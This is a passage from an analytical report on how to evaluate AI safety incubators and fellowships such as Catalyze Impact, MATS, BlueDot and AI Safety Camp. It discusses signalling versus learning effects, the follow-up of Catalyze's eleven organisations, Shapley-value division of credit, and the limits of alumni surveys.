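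Evidence from a Swiss start-up competition supports the same conclusion as the January draft. In *Certification or Cash Prize*, de Rassenfosse and van den Heuvel (2021) followed 987 start-ups through Venture Kick, which has three knockout stages. Winning the first stage brings hardly any cash, but it raised survival after two years by 22 percentage points and the chance of outside funding by 14 points, after controlling for judges' grades. Winning later stages, which bring much more money, had no detectable effect on average.

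The two studies differ on which ventures benefit. In the American data, internet and software ventures accounted for the effect of winning. In Switzerland, certification mainly helped science-based start-ups, while software companies got only a temporary boost from the cash. De Rassenfosse and van den Heuvel suggest that the Swiss judges were better at assessing science. Certification should matter most when funders are uncertain and trust the judges. An AI safety team with a technical method that experts can check might therefore gain more from it than a team with an unproven theory of how to influence policy.

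*Do Entrepreneurship Policies Work?* (Barrows, 2018) instead provides weak evidence that money mattered more than the label. It found that medium-sized prizes drove the benefits of 460 competitions in 113 countries. The evidence is weak because, as Howell notes, the chance of winning did not jump at the cut-off among firms whose outcomes Barrows could observe.

Access to funders can also help without any label. In *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship*, Howell and Nanda (2024) studied a Harvard Business School competition that assigned judges at random. Men assigned more venture capitalists as judges were substantially more likely to start a venture-backed company after graduating. Nobody had chosen these men as better than the rest, and a few minutes with an investor is unlikely to have taught them much.

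An effect of 8.5 to 13 points from winning a competition would be large compared with the effects of actual programmes. If the label of Start-Up Chile's entrepreneurship school had the same effect as an American competition win, it would account for roughly half of the school's estimated 21-point effect on raising outside capital. But admission to the basic programme was also a label, and it had no detectable effect on funding. A label's effect probably depends on who awards it and how many funders have heard of it.

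### When narrow losers stop applying

An early win can affect funding for years, an example of the "Matthew effect", the tendency of past success to bring more success. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranked applicants and followed the ranking strictly, so Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

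Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%). Yet publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so better measurable research doesn't explain the winners' later funding.

Part of the explanation is that narrow losers were less likely to apply again. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for the next grant in the series and 26% won it. Of the narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% won. Among those who applied, about 44% of earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of earlier losers. If losers had applied as often as winners and succeeded at their existing rate, about 15% would have won, closing 30% of the gap. If winners had applied only as often as losers, about 18% would have won,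 closing 52%. Differences in application rates therefore seem to explain between about 30% and 50% of the gap, assuming that those who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did.

The rest may be signalling, since reviewers could see who had won before. But the first grant might also have given winners time to write a better proposal. The evidence comes from one national scheme, and the effect elsewhere could be much smaller.

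If rejection makes people give up, comparing admitted founders with near misses will overstate how much a programme helps those it admits. Suppose 60% of admitted founders start an organisation, compared with 40% of near misses, but 50% of both groups would have done so if the programme had never existed. The comparison shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but if the groups are the same size, the programme hasn't increased the total number of organisations. Bol and colleagues suggest telling applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came, which an AI safety incubator could do by email.

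### Telling signalling from learning

One test is to look at outcomes that funders don't decide, such as whether an AI company uses a team's monitoring tool, or how experts rate its research without knowing who wrote it. However, money raised through the signal can pay for staff, who then produce better work. In the competitions Howell studied, winning also raised the chance of having at least ten employees by about 5 percentage points. To reduce this problem, assessors could rate the plans of admitted and narrowly rejected teams after the teaching ends but before demo day, when the label has had less time to bring in money.

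Revenue is another useful outcome because it comes from customers rather than funders. In *Beyond Demo Day*, Baek and Hegde (2026) linked about 750,000 American start-ups to 329 accelerators. They used a method economists developed for judging teachers to estimate each accelerator's *value added*, which is how much better its companies do than similar companies elsewhere. Most accelerators had negative value added, while a few had large positive effects. Companies from the better accelerators later had more revenue and employees, and the weak companies among them closed sooner. A label alone seems unlikely to make companies close sooner, so the earlier closures look more like a result of learning. But better ventures also chose better accelerators, so sorting may still explain some of the difference.

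A signal should also fade as an organisation builds a track record. In a standard model, a funder averages everything it knows, giving more weight to more reliable information. If $p$ is the reliability of what it knew beforehand, $s$ that of the admission decision and $r$ that of each year's results, the weight on admission after $n$ years is

$$\frac{s}{p+s+nr}.$$

If $p$, $s$ and $r$ are equal, the weight is a half at the start, a quarter after two years and an eighth after six. An advantage that disappears over this period might therefore have come from a signal, but an advantage from learning can also fade if founders without the programme eventually learn the same things. An advantage that lasts isn't necessarily due to learning, because one grant can help to win the next. In the Dutch study, the gap grew from €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight.

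Private feedback gives a cleaner test, because funders can't react to something they never see. In *Learning from Feedback* (2021), Howell used the fact that only some competitions told losers their rank. If $A$ is the share of ventures that founders abandoned, the effect of bad news is

$$(A_{\text{low}}-A_{\text{high}})_{\text{told}}-(A_{\text{low}}-A_{\text{high}})_{\text{not told}},$$

where "low" and "high" are the lower-ranked and higher-ranked losers. Low-ranked ventures close more often anyway, and subtracting the gap in competitions without feedback removes that tendency. Learning of a low rank raised abandonment by 13%. An earlier draft from 2017 puts the effect at about eight percentage points of survival, and found that founders responded more if they had not yet incorporated or raised outside money.

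This test shows that founders learn from being judged, so incubators could provide some of that benefit without admitting anyone. But like the comparison of experienced and new founders by Hallen and colleagues, the test can't show how much of a programme's total effect comes from learning.

### A field with few funders

A few funders decide most AI safety grants, which could make an incubator's label matter less or more. A large funder can meet most new teams itself, so it needs the incubator's opinion less. It also deals with the same incubators repeatedly, so an incubator that oversells its graduates will lose credibility. But if a large funder relies on the label, a team without it has few other funders to approach.

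Funders and programmes also overlap. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, warns that its figures may count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot. If one funder pays for an incubator and then funds its graduates, the later grants aren't independent evidence that the incubator chose or taught well. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* makes a similar point about global health, arguing that the charity evaluator GiveWell can't count as a counterweight to Coefficient Giving because Coefficient Giving has delegated around $1 billion of grantmaking to it.

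Small donors probably depend on labels more. Catalyze Impact runs a seed funding network partly for them. Before a round in February 2025, it said the nonprofit side was for people and organisations able to give at least $15,000 a year, and aimed to provide about $50,000 to $300,000 to each new organisation. A separate network was for people with at least $20,000 a year to invest. Members could choose for themselves or defer to independent experts, and had no obligation to give.

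Each nonprofit round had three to six proposals, mostly from Catalyze's own graduates, and took members two to ten hours. At 20 minutes to a little over three hours per proposal, members must rely heavily on Catalyze's selection or on the experts. Catalyze Impact credits the network with the first funding for "a number of" the 11 organisations in its pilot. This funding could only be a start for some teams, such as More Light, which wanted about $700,000 for its first year, whereas Lyra Research was looking for $100,000.

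This funding shows that the network gave teams access to money, but it doesn't show that the incubator improved them. A similar team outside the programme would rarely have reached these donors. Whether the field benefits also depends on where the donors would otherwise have given their money.

### Is screening a service in its own right?

Signalling can be worth paying for. In the invented example with 100 applicants, ten good teams got money they would not otherwise have had, and the field gained their work. A fellowship can also benefit employers by helping them find a good researcher quickly. On this view, an evaluation that subtracts every selection effect leaves out part of the programme's benefit.

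This argument is stronger when more funders use the screening. Suppose an incubator spends 10 hours assessing each of the 100 teams, or 1,000 hours in all. A funder that would have spent the same time on each team can now assess only the 20 admitted, which saves it 800 hours. With one funder, total assessment time therefore rises by 200 hours. With five funders who would each have assessed every team, it falls by 3,000. Screening is therefore more valuable when there are many small donors than when one grantmaker dominates the field.

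Funders who rely on the same incubator's screening also share its mistakes. If five funders each have an independent 40% chance of missing a good team, all five will miss it about 1% of the time, but if they all follow one incubator with the same error rate, that rises to 40%.

Screening doesn't require an incubator. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a public database of AI safety funding opportunities with a "trust and signal layer", and a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000. If funders mainly want to know which teams are promising, an incubator could publish a shortlist of consenting finalists and skip the months of teaching.

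Funders could measure the time saved by logging the hours they spend on graduates and on other applicants of similar size and type. Employers who hire a graduate could say what they would have spent to find someone as good. These savings should be set against the hours that the programme and its applicants spend on admissions.

Measuring whether an incubator's screening improves funders' decisions takes an experiment. Grantmakers could score old proposals written before the teams joined any programme, with a random half of the grantmakers told which teams an incubator later admitted. Researchers would then compare both sets of scores with independent ratings of the teams' later work, using only teams that received similar funding so that differences in money don't explain the result. If the grantmakers who knew about admission predicted no better, admission would have influenced funding without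 helping funders choose better.

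## What is known about AI safety organisations that came out of these programmes?

Catalyze Impact published targets for its incubator in 2023, about a year before its pilot began, so we can compare its reported results with those targets.

### Catalyze's plan and its results

In a funding request on Manifund, Catalyze set out its targets and asked for $635,000 to bring up to 20 people together for three months. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, which it said was enough for an adjusted version. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Later in 2025, Catalyze closed the Manifund project with a short report that covered little of what it had planned to measure.

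| Target from 2023 | What the closing report gives |
|---|---|
| At least 8 researchers and 8 entrepreneurs take part | A link to a list of 11 organisations |
| At least 30% of organisations each raise over $1 million within a year | Nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal Research and $15,000 for Wiser Human |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | No figure, though the two years run until early 2027 |
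| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | Participants "rated the program highly" |
| At least three in five find a co-founder they still work with four months later | No figure |
| Participants meet an average of 20 people they could ask for a favour | No figure |

To meet the funding target, four of the 11 organisations would have needed to raise more than $1 million each. The three amounts in the report total about $315,000, but they cover only money from Catalyze's own seed funding circle, and the year wasn't over yet. The target was probably unrealistic anyway. When Catalyze Impact introduced the organisations, ten of them said how much they were seeking, and only one wanted more than $1 million. Missing the target would therefore be weak evidence against the incubator.

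Catalyze Impact has published its estimate of 11 months saved in two versions. The version in a job advertisement it posted in September 2025 mentions organisations it enabled as well as those it sped up. The closing report gives only an average for participants, of about 11 months.

The closing report's average seems to include everyone, even people who would never have founded anything without the programme. These people have no delay to report, so someone has to make up a figure for them. If ten founders gained six months each and an eleventh put down five years to mean "never", the average would be about 11 months. The advertisement seems to avoid this problem by treating such people separately. Neither the report nor the advertisement gives the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it.

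By the end of the in-person phase, 85% of participants thought their time in the programme had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. However, someone who would have founded the same organisation alone, but more slowly, could also have given that rating.

### The eleven organisations

The table shows what each organisation planned when Catalyze introduced it. A dash in the last column means the closing report has no news of that organisation.

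| Organisation | What it set out to do | Founders listed | Money sought | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Turn research on controlling untrustworthy AI into usable tools | 1 | $500,000 | Raised nearly $190,000 in two months |
| Wiser Human | Model threats from AI agents and test safeguards | 2 | $400,000 | Received $15,000 |
| Unnamed start-up | Build a platform to automate AI safety research | 1 | $400,000 | Became part of Coordinal Research |
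| Lyra Research | Automate AI safety research with AI agents | 1 | $100,000 | Became part of Coordinal Research |
| AI Leadership Collective | Run fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | 2 | $264,000 for six months | One founder reported seed funding for a communications project |
| TamperSec | Build a secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware | 1 | Up to $2 million | – |
| Netholabs | Record mouse brains, as a step towards emulating whole brains | 3 | Not stated | – |
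| More Light | Protect insiders who speak up at AI companies | 1 | About $700,000 | – |
| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to their context | 1 | $100,000 to $500,000 | – |
| Anchor Research | Test whether AI agents stay safe over days or weeks | 1 | $50,000 to $200,000 | – |
| Aintelope | Simulate the brain mechanisms behind social behaviour | 2 | 475,000, currency not stated | – |

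Catalyze introduced eleven organisations, but that is not the number operating in late 2026. Two of the eleven entries are one company, because the founders of Lyra Research and the unnamed start-up had almost the same plan and joined forces. AI Leadership Collective had either changed direction within months or been replaced by something else. Anyone who follows up the cohort will have to decide whether such a change counts as survival.

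One of the programme's main purposes was to find people a co-founder, yet seven of the 11 organisations have only one listed founder. Of the 16 founders on the list, nine had a co-founder, and the merger raises that to 11, or 69%. This appears to exceed Catalyze's target of three in five, but the list omits anyone who left the programme without an organisation, and it doesn't show which co-founders met at Catalyze and which arrived together.

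At least one organisation, TamperSec, was under way before the programme started. Jonathan Happel had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before Catalyze's pilot began, so Catalyze may have helped TamperSec but can't have caused him to start it. Luthien is a better candidate for an organisation that the programme created. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, had been a machine learning engineer at Meta and Amazon, and told Catalyze that he had started the programme with "no idea how to build a company or a non-profit". Three months after it ended, he had enough money for more than a year.

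Of the four founders quoted in the closing report, only Ronak Mehta of Coordinal Research says outright that the organisation would not exist without Catalyze. Dhyani credits Catalyze with the structure, information and connections he needed to make Luthien real. Cecilia Callas of AI Leadership Collective says the programme made her and her co-founder faster and more successful. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human describes candid feedback, contacts and a sense of accountability.

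### Coordinal, from application to closure

Mehta finished the MATS research fellowship in the autumn of 2024 and decided to leave a job as a machine learning engineer. People in AI safety were saying that the field needed more founders, and Catalyze was about to run its pilot, so Mehta applied. While preparing the application, Mehta scored possible projects, and a platform on which AI would do safety research stood out. A researcher would describe an experiment, and the system would write the code, run it and report the results.

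The idea thus came from applying to the incubator, before Catalyze had admitted anyone, so a rejected applicant could have benefited in the same way. A near-miss comparison would not detect this benefit, because it helps applicants on both sides of the cut-off.

During the programme Mehta worked with one potential co-founder, but they split up towards the end of January 2025. Mehta then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, who was also a MATS graduate and had founded the unnamed start-up. They spent much of the next few months applying for grants, without success. In April, a contact from a co-working space put them back in touch with a funder who had turned both down when they pitched at Catalyze. This time, after a carefully written email, they raised $125,000.

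If that funder belonged to Catalyze's seed funding circle, this money probably made up most of the $110,000 that Catalyze credits to the circle. Catalyze would then have made the first introduction, but the money also depended on a second introduction by someone else and a better pitch.

Mehta and Thibodeau set up a company, ran workshops for MATS and joined the AI track of 5050 in September 2025. They parted in October. Mehta started working with a new co-founder in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026.

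In a last push, Mehta spent about $30,000 on computing to improve the system's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Its average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62 in a month, on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was exhausted and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget because of a lack of research experience, and Coordinal wound down.

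Mehta had earlier told Catalyze Impact, "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze." That is plausible, since Coordinal needed both its founders and they teamed up through the programme. But Thibodeau had already been working on automating alignment research, and might have built a similar organisation alone or with another MATS graduate.

If Catalyze did cause Coordinal to exist, it added one organisation that lasted a little over a year. Coordinal would still count towards Catalyze's co-founder target, because Mehta and Thibodeau were working together four months after the programme. They stopped working together about four months after that. Mehta partly blames the funding system for Coordinal's closure, but also thinks that working alone, or without an organisation, might have been better.

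### Apollo, Timaeus and the organisations that needed no incubator

Two of the best-known organisations to come out of these programmes, Apollo Research and Timaeus, started at MATS, a research fellowship that wasn't primarily trying to produce founders. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, were both in the 58-person winter 2022–23 cohort.

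In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hobbhahn explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have similar research plans and are also pleasant to work with. At MATS, Hobbhahn and potential co-founders could follow each other's research and get to know each other without committing to anything.

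This explanation can be partly checked, because it would be much weaker if Apollo's founders already knew each other well before MATS. It also describes something that a grant to Hobbhahn alone would not have provided. But Hobbhahn already had experience of independent alignment research, and might have founded another organisation with other people. MATS also published a survey answer in which a respondent said that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without the fellowship. That answer probably also came from Hobbhahn, so it adds little independent evidence.

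The survey answer about Timaeus is more hesitant. It begins "Very hard to say", suggests that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, and adds that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". That estimate is for the agenda rather than the organisation, and "we" may well mean the founders. If so, it describes the founders' contribution to the field, and the answer gives no estimate of what MATS contributed to Timaeus.

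Two other survey answers concern organisations that MATS alumni founded. According to one, Cadenza Labs would "probably" not have existed in any version without MATS. According to the other, MATS sped up PRISM Eval by more than six months, made it much better and was "possibly" the reason it existed at all. All three can be reasonable if the founder was unsure whether, without MATS, PRISM Eval would have started later and been worse or would not have existed. But counting it as both an organisation created and one brought forward would exaggerate the effect.

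Other AI safety organisations started before there were incubators for them. The research organisation MIRI dates from 2000, and ARC and Redwood Research date from 2021. All three provided mentors for Hobbhahn's MATS cohort, about two years before Catalyze's pilot. Apollo and Timaeus also predate the pilot.

These examples prove that people can found AI safety organisations without an incubator, but they don't show how many of today's founders would have done so. They include only founders who managed alone, so they leave out people who had a good idea in 2021, never found a co-founder and took a job instead.

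### When the programme supplies the idea

A programme has a stronger claim to have created an organisation if it came up with the idea. Charity Entrepreneurship, which has incubated more than 50 charities in various fields since 2018, chooses promising ideas and then looks for people to carry them out. It recommended six ideas for the eight-week cohort that began in February 2026.

Catalyze's original plan required researchers to propose an organisation, and a panel of outside experts would help judge the proposals. Researchers who were selected would already have an idea that experts liked, so they may have been close to founding an organisation. The entrepreneurs who would join them didn't need an idea of their own, so the programme is more likely to have caused them to become founders.

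Suppose that someone has a 30% chance of founding a charity without any programme. If they do found one, there is a 10% chance that they will choose the idea that the incubator would have given them. With the incubator, they are certain to found that charity. The incubator raises the chance that they found this particular charity by

$$1-(0.3\times 0.1)=0.97,$$

but it raises the expected number of charities they found by only

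$$1-0.3=0.7.$$

The incubator can therefore be almost sure that this founder would not have started this charity alone, but much less sure that it created an additional founder. Someone else might also have used the idea, especially if the incubator published it. The 0.97 would then overstate the incubator's effect on whether the charity exists.

Catalyze's own origin shows why the 30% shouldn't be zero. Alexandra Bos, who started it, had been in roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship the year before. People who get that far may found an organisation even if it isn't one the incubator recommended.

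An incubator's claim to have created an organisation is also easier to check if the incubator supplied the idea. It can ask applicants what they would like to found before showing them its own list of ideas, and keep the dated answers. If nobody on a team had mentioned the idea, the incubator has evidence that doesn't depend on what the founders remember years later. This wouldn't work for Coordinal, because Mehta found the idea while applying.

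Catalyze Impact may be moving closer to this model. In its 2025 advertisement, it promised to help entrepreneurs decide on a direction and said each future programme would target critical gaps in AI safety. If Catalyze chooses the gap but founders decide what organisation to start, its claim to have created the organisation will be stronger than if founders had chosen both, but weaker than if Catalyze had.

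### Sharing the credit

TamperSec credits support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Entrepreneurs First's def/acc stream and Catalyze. MATS alumni founded Luthien and Coordinal, and Catalyze incubated them, so both programmes can claim them. When Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave Catalyze $15,000 in its early days, he disclosed that he expected many of its participants to be MATS alumni, and that funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved.

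Two programmes can each be correct that an organisation would not exist without them, so adding up their claims can count the same organisation twice.

Suppose programmes A and B both helped one organisation. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if it would exist with the help of the programmes in the set $S$, and 0 if it would not. The usual way to measure A's effect is to remove A and leave B in place:

$$v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\}).$$

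If the organisation needed both programmes, removing either one would have prevented it, so each programme can correctly claim one organisation, for a total of two. If either programme would have been enough, removing only one would have changed nothing, so each should claim zero, even though the organisation would not exist without at least one of them.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the programmes arrive in a random order. Each gets credit for whatever changes when it arrives, and its share is the average over all possible orders. With two programmes, A's share is

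$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(\{A\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\big].$$

The first bracket covers the case where A arrives first, and the second covers the case where B is already there. If the organisation needed both A and B, A gets no credit for arriving first and full credit for arriving second. If either was enough, the reverse is true. A's credit averages to a half in both situations.

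| | Effect of removing each programme | Total | Shapley value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation needed both | 1 | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| Either would have been enough | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| It would have existed anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values can also divide credit unequally. Suppose a founder needed a fellowship to meet a co-founder, and the pair then needed either of two incubators. The three programmes can be added in six possible orders. Adding the fellowship makes the founding possible in four of them, and adding each incubator does so in one. The fellowship therefore gets two-thirds of the credit and each incubator gets a sixth. If MATS and Catalyze were both necessary for Coordinal's founding, each gets half the credit for it. 5050 gets none, because the company already existed when it joined 5050, though the programme may have helped it in other ways.

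These shares depend on who is counted. Coordinal also needed Mehta, Thibodeau and perhaps the funder who invested in it. If all three were as necessary as MATS and Catalyze, each of the five would get a fifth. Before programmes can add up their shares, they have to agree on whether founders and funders get any. They also have to estimate what would have happened with each combination of helpers, and founders' statements rarely cover more than one. Hobbhahn's, for example, covers only what would have happened without MATS.

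A fair division of credit isn't always a good guide to funding, either. Suppose an organisation is worth $200,000 to a funder and needs both programmes, each of which must spend $120,000 to support it. Funding both would cost $240,000, so the funder should fund neither. The simple counterfactual measure credits each programme with the full $200,000, so both wrongly appear worth funding. Shapley values credit each with $100,000, which is less than its cost and correctly suggests turning both down. But if one programme has already spent its money, funding the other secures $200,000 of value for $120,000, and the simple measure gives the right answer.

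If either programme alone would have been enough, both measures are misleading. Each programme's credit is zero under the simple measure and $100,000 under the Shapley value, which is less than the $120,000 it costs. A funder following either measure would reject both programmes, even though paying for just one would gain $200,000 of value. The funder would do better to compare the cost and results of four options: paying for neither programme, A alone, B alone, or both.

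## What do AI safety programmes report, and what can their surveys show?

Founders' statements are usually about one organisation. Programmes also publish figures for whole cohorts, most often the share of alumni who now work in AI safety.

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes publish about their results. The programmes range from BlueDot's courses to fellowships such as MATS and Astra. None is an incubator, but incubators publish the same kinds of figures.

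| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that publish it | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 of 17 | How many alumni would have got there anyway |
| The response rate of the survey behind a claim | 2 | Whether successful alumni were more likely to reply |
| The full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 | Whether the money would do more elsewhere |
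| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 | Whether staff picked the most flattering measure later |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 | How far the programme trusts its own number |

The audit covers only public evidence, so a programme with a good private study could still score zero. But funders commit large sums based on limited evidence. The auditor counted at least $70 million spent on such programmes, and noted that Kairos, which runs several of them, had just raised $50 million based on a self-described "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people.

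The highest figures also tend to appear in promotional material. LASR Labs, a research programme, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives its 70% figure in an appeal for donations, which also states the numbers behind it (58 of 83 people).

### BlueDot's 25%

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of a course. It doesn't define an impactful role there, give the number of graduates behind the figure or explain how it counted them.

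Suppose 1,000 people start a course, 600 finish it, 200 answer a survey, and 50 of those report a new role that they consider impactful. Those 50 people are 25% of respondents, 8% of graduates and 5% of everyone who started. A programme could publish any of these percentages, but none would show what the course contributed.

BlueDot has been more open in the past. For *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, its staff looked up all 342 people they had offered a place on that year's course, and also sent out a survey. Of the 342, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. Staff then reread the applications of the additional 105 and found that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot credits the course with bringing them into the field.

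At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into AI safety, but £7,500 for each of the 20.

Even 20 may be too high. BlueDot says in its analysis that "most of" the 20 would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion counts all of them. Interest in AI also rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, and people who apply for a course on AI alignment are already curious about it, so some might have entered the field anyway. The 342 may include some who barely took part, since BlueDot kept no reliable record of attendance that year. Staff could have checked much of this by looking up the 108 applicants who received no offer. If 6% of them had also moved into the field from outside it, the course's apparent effect on careers would disappear.

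However, BlueDot says the course helped the remaining 85 find good roles sooner. That may be true, but the analysis includes no estimate of how much sooner.

### The MATS survey

MATS has published the fullest account of any survey in the audit. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. MATS reports that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment. That figure includes the 29% of respondents who were doing research independently, which leaves 49% with a job or internship in the field.

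Because MATS gives the response rate, readers can work out how wrong the headline might be. If $r$ is the share of alumni who replied, $p_R$ the share of them working on alignment and $p_N$ the same share among those who didn't reply, the true figure is

$$p = r\,p_R+(1-r)\,p_N = 0.46\times 0.78 + 0.54\,p_N .$$

The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't show where.

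There is slight evidence that alumni who respond late or not at all differ from the rest. Only one person in the main results reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two more alumni who chose that answer completed the survey in September 2024, too late for the published percentages, and MATS added them in a correction. The label is imprecise, though, because one of the three described the work as building start-ups that boost AI safety.

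The survey question closest to the counterfactual was about publications. MATS reports that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% must refer to a smaller group, presumably the 49 or so who had, which would make it about 38 people. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which is much easier to publish than a conference paper.

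The 78% figure combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, so it is consistent with very different effects. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, and "probably" means 75%. If everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", MATS caused about 20% of the publications. If everyone chose "probably", it caused about 59%.

The auditor also highlighted the result that 30% of alumni would have attended without a stipend. The auditor argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached the field anyway, so MATS may be mistaking its skill at selection for an effect of the programme. That is possible, but someone who would give up $4,800 a month, the stipend in summer 2023, must also think the programme offers something hard to get elsewhere. The result is better evidence that MATS could pay some fellows less than that it made no difference to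 them.

MATS also asked whether the programme had done any harm, which few surveys of this kind do. One respondent thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their job. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Even when a programme causes a career change, that change may not benefit the field.

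### Newer figures from MATS

MATS's figures for its alumni vary with the group counted and the definition used. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. With 446 fellows so far, that would be about 45 founders. In its retrospective on the 2024 extension, a follow-on phase for some fellows, MATS reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had no job yet. It also reported that 6% were at technical safety organisations and a third were researching independently. Ryan Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, said in 2026 that an updated impact analysis was under way.

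MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis of the survey treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni were more likely to answer. Its summary puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. Yet its figures for 106 alumni work out at 95% in AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so most of them must be counted in both groups. A researcher on a safety team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could reasonably belong in either group, but the overlap means the figures don't show how many alumni joined independent safety organisations.

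Respondents to the same survey reported how MATS had helped them. Better research or technical skills received 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. If these answers are right, MATS helps its fellows in good part by making employers notice them. This may add little to the field if the fellows take jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

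### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams under a research mentor for a few weeks. It is the only programme in the audit that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suspects it did so because its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same.

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, tried to count the researchers who would not have joined the field without the camp. They surveyed all past participants, but only 24, about one in ten, replied. Because the response was so low, they also searched for publications by 101 participants from three of the camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. Their methods gave very different results.

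| How they counted converts | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming no converts among those who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable estimate, about half the figure from taking the survey at face value. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

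The assessment then estimated that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher it adds. The organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants, and the estimate pairs the smallest budget with the 5% rate and the largest with the 10% rate. This assumes that a camp with the larger budget would convert twice as many people, for which the assessment has no evidence. Without that assumption, the range is $6,000 to $60,000.

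Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so some apparent converts may not have needed it. Excluding participants with research experience only partly addresses this. A beginner may have been about to start publishing anyway, and an experienced researcher from another area may have switched because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend. If 4% of such a group had begun publishing over the same years, the camp's estimated effect would fall from 7.9 percentage points to 3.9, and the estimated cost of each added researcher would double.

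The assessors were also close to the programme. Both directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp, and one of them called it pivotal in the survey. The report discloses these connections, and Holton, who led the work, says the investigation was independent. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, but found several clear cases.

The assessment also links Apollo Research to the camp. The camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders among their alumni, and survey respondents named Apollo as a project they had pursued with people from the camp. Hobbhahn may still be right that Apollo would not exist without MATS, but it might not exist without the camp either.

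### If the aim is speed

BlueDot and AI Safety Camp both tried to count the people who entered AI safety because of their programmes. Responding to Holton and Yagudin's assessment, however, Kidd argued that MATS should be judged mainly on how much faster it helps people become researchers. Training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. In Kidd's view, a typical fellow without MATS would apply for a grant, move to a city with other researchers and email mentors in the hope of a reply.

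This is a reasonable aim, but assessing it requires evidence about timing, and MATS has published little of that. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If those groups gained nine months and three and a half months on average, the average gain across all alumni surveyed would be about six weeks. The real benefit could be larger, since the calculation leaves out people who would never have published otherwise, and a publication is only one step in a career.

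Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. He expects that it did the same for its other large grantees. If so, the main funder may know much more than the audit suggests. But outsiders can't check whether those investigations followed up rejected applicants, and other donors can't use them.

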